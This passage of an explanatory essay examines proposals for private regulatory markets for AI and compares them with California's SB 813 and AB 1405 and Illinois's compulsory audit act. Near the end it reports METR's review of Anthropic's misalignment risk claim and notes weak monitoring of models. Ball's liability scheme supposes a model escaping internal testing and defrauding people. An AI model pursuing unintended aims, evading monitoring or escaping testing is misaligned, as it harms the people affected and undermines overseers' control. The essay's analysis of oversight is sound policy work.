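Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that mostly copied whoever was doing best and occasionally tried something else. Under bounties, regulators ended up low-quality, and companies behaved as they would have with no regulation. Under vigilant incentives, many regulators became high-quality and companies behaved more safely, though some regulators still grew complacent.

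A government agency that regulated companies directly, with the same 60 per cent chance of catching unsafe ones, prevented more unsafe behaviour. But it also slowed companies down when society would have gained more from speed than it lost from risk. Private regulators did this less because they stopped investing in tests when the tests did not change companies' behaviour. Bova and colleagues therefore favour the regulatory market when the government does not know how large the risk is. That advantage matters less for catastrophic risks, because in their model slowing companies too much is no longer an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough.

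The model also leaves out the main reasons to distrust private regulators. In the model, companies cannot shop around for a lenient regulator, and Bova and colleagues say they do not model capture. The government, not the AI companies, pays the rewards for good regulators, and it always finds out when a regulator has missed unsafe behaviour. The results are useful advice on how to pay private regulators if government oversight works, but they don't show whether it would.

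### Too few frontier developers

Private regulators can compete only if there are enough companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark say that if only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI, the market probably can't support several regulators, each with several clients. This is a serious problem for frontier models, because few companies can afford to build them. If six developers were split equally among three regulators, each regulator would have two clients. Losing one would mean losing half its fees, so a developer could put a lot of pressure on its regulator just by threatening to leave.

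Hadfield and Clark's best reply is that the market could be global, so a private regulator could work for developers in several countries. It could also sell its services to the far more numerous companies that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. Both would make it less dependent on any one developer. But testing a frontier model for bioweapon risk takes different skills from checking a bank's lending software, so demand from companies that use AI would not necessarily create much competition in frontier testing. The proposal seems better suited to common uses of AI, like hiring software, than to the most advanced models.

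### Rare catastrophes

Hadfield's reply to the capture argument depends on the government noticing when a private regulator fails, which is hard if the harm is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a careful regulator's clients have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, the careful regulator has about a 99 per cent chance of a clean record, but the careless one still has about a 90 per cent chance. The government would learn very little from a clean record, and a careless regulator could collect fees for years before anyone found out.

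The best reply is that the government can check the regulators' tests, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by David Rahman, in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government could give private regulators a model with a known dangerous ability and see which ones find it. It could then estimate each regulator's detection rate, which Bova and colleagues recommend tracking, without anyone being harmed.

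These checks would catch a regulator that skipped tests or hid bad results. They would be less useful against unforeseen dangers, because officials can plant only the flaws they know about. The colleges in Gujarat also had an established way to measure pollution, whereas AI testing has nothing as reliable yet. So secret checks could do a lot to limit capture, but they would not prove that a private regulator's methods could prevent a catastrophe.

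### Which safeguards address which failures?

Hadfield and Clark suggest several protections, and the evidence from other markets supports adding assigned auditors. Each of them deals with a different failure:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on market share | A regulator becomes too important to close | Two agencies dominate credit ratings |
| Easy switching | Companies are stuck with an inefficient regulator | US brokerage firms have no alternative to FINRA |
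| Conflict-of-interest rules | A regulator depends on a client for more than its fee | Boeing managed the staff who certified its aircraft |
| Assigned auditors | Companies shop for leniency | Auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution readings |
| Funded public oversight | Nobody notices weak regulation | The FAA reviewed little of the work it delegated |

Some of these safeguards work against each other. To make switching easy, Hadfield wants companies to be able to take their data to a new regulator. This would help companies leave a regulator that wastes their money, but it would equally help them leave one they find too strict. Limits on market share would be hard to apply to frontier AI, where a regulator with three clients might have half the market.

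Conflict-of-interest rules could stop a private regulator from selling consulting to its clients or being part-owned by them. That would remove the kind of incentive New York garages had to pass cars at inspection so they could keep the owners' repair work. But the regulator would still depend on its clients for fees. Assigning regulators to companies would address that dependence directly, but they would no longer compete for clients.

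One compromise would be to let AI companies choose their private regulator but not the people who check its work. The government would assign independent testers to repeat a random sample of each regulator's tests and would pay them from a levy on the whole industry. Private regulators could still compete on cost, and the testers would have no clients to please. The government would still have to revoke the licences of regulators that the testers caught being lenient, even if powerful AI companies objected.

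## How much of the idea has been put into practice?

As of December 2026, no government appears to have created a full regulatory market for AI. The closest attempts are two American state schemes for third-party audits, in which an outside body assesses a company or its AI systems but makes no rules for it. Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an auditor every year from 2028. California will officially recognise some auditors as experts, but companies won't have to use them.

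### A workshop in Toronto

In April 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research institute at the University of Toronto that Hadfield used to direct, brought together 33 experts from across North America to work out how to set up a regulatory market for AI. The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarises the resulting 2025 report, which identified three gaps. Governments needed clearer goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and faster ways to oversee private regulators. The market needed licensing systems, insurance and official guidance. Finally, the idea needed testing, so the report recommended pilot projects that would also help refine the tools for licensing and evaluation.

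The institute says that regulatory markets are no longer just theoretical. Its example is TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company that worked with the firm Armilla AI on a bilingual evaluation of the performance, robustness, bias and fairness of its AI customer service tool. This is some evidence that private firms can do the testing a regulatory market would need. But the institute mentions no government target that the tool had to meet and no licence that Armilla could lose for poor work, so we can learn little from the project about whether the rest of the model would work.

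### California's verifiers and auditors

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organisations", which are AI auditors that the state's Government Operations Agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for revoking it. The law sets no deadline for designating any auditors.

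Part of this looks like the licensing stage of a regulatory market. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, the agency judges them, and more than one applicant can qualify. But the agency does not set a result that AI systems must achieve, and a designated verifier can't order its clients to change anything. The law also states that no company has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

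The agency must also set up working groups that include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts to help identify standards. Hadfield and Clark complained that engineers from the companies concerned dominate standards committees. California's groups will be more mixed and will have a public agency in charge, but the law doesn't specify who decides how much risk is acceptable.

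AB 1405 applies more widely, to anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must join a public registry run by the same agency before they sell or carry out such an audit. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registration mainly requires an auditor to disclose its certifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The auditor doesn't have to pass a test, but it must assign competent people to each audit.

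Both laws try to keep auditors independent. Under SB 813, a verifier may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors may not audit their own work. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An individual auditor may not seek a job with the client during the audit, but may accept one as soon as the audit ends. An earlier version of the bill would have required a 12-month wait.

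These rules would stop the most obvious conflicts of interest, but companies would still choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. AB 1405 lets people report misconduct and lets the agency investigate and remove an auditor. Neither law requires the agency to repeat a sample of the auditors' work, which was one of the measures in the Gujarat experiment.

SB 813 is also vague about what happens if a verifier's work proves ineffective. When deciding whether to end a verifier's designation, the agency must consider factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The list doesn't include harm caused by a system the verifier assessed. The agency could act if the harm cast doubt on the verifier's competence, but a verifier that had followed the accepted standards could probably keep its designation.

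### The protection from lawsuits that California dropped

SB 813 was originally closer to a regulatory market. Under the March 2025 draft, California's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Each body would have developed its own standards, and the attorney general could have revoked its designation if a model it had certified caused significant harm. Certification was voluntary, but anyone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model could have used the certificate as a defence, unless the misconduct was intentional.

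A voluntary scheme has to reward AI companies for joining, because they otherwise have little reason to submit to a strict regulator. Hadfield and Clark would avoid this problem by requiring companies to hire one. Dean Ball (2025) names their work as one of his largest inspirations in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, but his scheme makes oversight optional. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813.

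In Ball's proposal, a government commission licenses several private bodies, which set safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It can still be sued over its own use of a model, for example if a model escapes from internal testing and defrauds people.

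Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If someone uses a telephone to commit fraud, the victims can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks a developer of general-purpose AI is in a similar position. Courts often ask whether a manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen a harm. Ball argues that because intelligence is involved in nearly everything people do, it is hard to say what an AI developer could not have foreseen. He also worries that judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI.

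The California Senate Judiciary Committee took a very different view in its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The analysis imagines a company that buys certified AI for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of the cars then kills a pedestrian. Under the draft bill, the pedestrian's family could not have held either the car company or the AI developer liable, even if both had been negligent.

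This example wouldn't apply to Ball's proposal, which excludes self-driving cars and protects developers only against claims about misuse. But the committee's two broader objections do apply to it. The first is that once a company is certified, it has less financial reason to look for dangers the certificate doesn't cover. The second is that private bodies that compete for business have a reason to lower their standards.

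Ball's answer to the second objection is that when the government revokes a private body's licence, all its clients lose protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lenient body, because a disaster caused by another client could expose the developer to lawsuits. This improves on a scheme in which only the private body suffers, though Ball himself calls the mechanism blunt. The threat also has to be believable, and a government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certified half of the frontier developers, because doing so would expose them all to lawsuits at once.

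A more practical objection was that there might have been little competition from the start. Fathom, which hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one body and could not have changed the plans applicants submitted.

The protection shrank as the bill advanced. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a "rebuttable presumption", meaning a court would assume the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this version, dated May 2025. By January 2026, the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). A California Assembly analysis describes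 a version in which the commission would write both minimum standards and more demanding ones. Amendments in August 2026 removed the commission and those standards.

The final law says only that an audit done under a standard identified through the SB 813 process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. This probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, had already told the judiciary committee that courts can consider whether a company followed good safety standards. So companies have no strong legal reason to join California's voluntary scheme. They may still want an audit to win customers' trust, which the committee thought might be enough of an incentive.

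### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois took the opposite approach in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model must hire an independent auditor every year if its annual revenue is above $500 million. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

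The audit covers the company's compliance with the main section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires each large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition only includes harm that the model contributes to in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

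The act doesn't say how unlikely such a disaster must be. The developer decides which capabilities are dangerous enough to need safeguards, and which safeguards to use. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company complied with the act even if its plan was too weak. A private company still chooses the acceptable level of risk, so what Hadfield calls the democratic deficit remains.

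The act is stronger on auditors' access to information. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the full text of documents it publishes with redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. California's two laws give auditors no comparable right to information, though AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in what they could see.

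Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The report must describe any material departures from the act and assess the developer's internal controls. It can recommend improvements, but the auditor cannot impose them.

The attorney general enforces the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

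Illinois doesn't license the auditors. They must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But a developer that disliked one auditor's report could hire another the following year, and the state has no licence to revoke if an auditor is too lenient.

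| | Regulatory market | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets outcomes? | The government | SB 813 sets none; audits check compliance with other state laws | The state defines catastrophic risk, but developers set their own thresholds |
| Is oversight compulsory? | Yes | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 |
| Do private bodies make rules for companies? | Yes | No | No |
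| Do they compete for clients? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How can they lose their status? | Their clients miss the required outcomes | Misconduct, conflicts of interest or poor work | They have no licence to lose |

California and Illinois have each adopted a different part of the proposal. California plans to approve private bodies but not to require AI companies to use them. Illinois requires companies to use a private body, which doesn't need the state's approval. Neither state lets a private body turn a public goal into binding requirements, which is the main job of a private regulator.

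### Who supports these schemes, and why

Fathom has promoted voluntary certification beyond California. Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation* reports that legislators introduced bills to establish it in at least four states. Fathom bases its approach on Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies light bulbs. The comparison is incomplete because engineers know what makes a light bulb dangerous, but nobody has an equally settled test for whether a frontier model is dangerous.

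According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both Californian bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association that lists OpenAI as a member, opposed SB 813 in a letter to McNerney. It argued that California should not designate expert auditors before the field has settled on good methods, because official approval could favour one method too early. It also pointed out that the bill did not require applicants to have a minimum level of experience or independently validated methods.

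Hadfield and Clark would instead make oversight compulsory first, to give private firms a reason to develop good methods. SB 813 carries the risk that the Business Software Alliance warns about, but it doesn't require AI companies to buy oversight, and those purchases are supposed to produce better methods.

The alliance also feared that the clause about lawsuits would make voluntary audits compulsory in practice, because a company without an audit might look careless in court. If so, SB 813 would create more demand for audits than its wording suggests. The alliance preferred that companies run risk-management programmes and assess the effects of their own systems, which would be cheaper but would give outsiders no new reason to believe the results.

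The trade groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the 2025 draft partly because it excluded industry from the certifying bodies. Consumer and children's groups also opposed it, mainly because of its protection from lawsuits. One coalition of these groups said that legislators should simply require AI companies to accept regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must. The coalition is closer than Fathom to Hadfield and Clark in wanting regulation to be mandatory, but it also objected to giving public authority to private bodies.

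### What auditors can do now

Illinois's act requires audits of AI developers, and a few organisations already examine frontier AI companies from outside. One is METR, a non-profit best known for measuring what AI models can do. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a 2026 opinion piece in CPA Practice Advisor, therefore exaggerates a little when it says that the act describes a profession that does not exist.

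In 2026 METR investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. Otherwise, METR would have had to find that money in addition to its staff costs.

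Such an arrangement could satisfy rules against paying for a favourable result if the credits came without conditions. But the company under investigation would still influence how much investigating its critics could do. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois may charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the act. Legislators could extend that fee to pay for auditors' computing, so that no developer decided how much its own auditor received.

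METR's other recent work shows why access matters. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning from pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

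METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reviewer with only the published report would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. METR's criticism is also modest evidence that outside reviewers don't always flatter the companies that give them access. But no law required Anthropic to share the examples or act on the criticism.

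Researchers have begun to define what a thorough audit would involve. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". These range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Illinois doesn't specify how thorough its audits must be, so a company could be reported as compliant after either a brief review of documents or a long technical investigation.

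More money and access would make the deeper kind of audit possible but would not supply the missing science. METR said it was not confident its methods would detect a higher level of risk at Anthropic if there were one.
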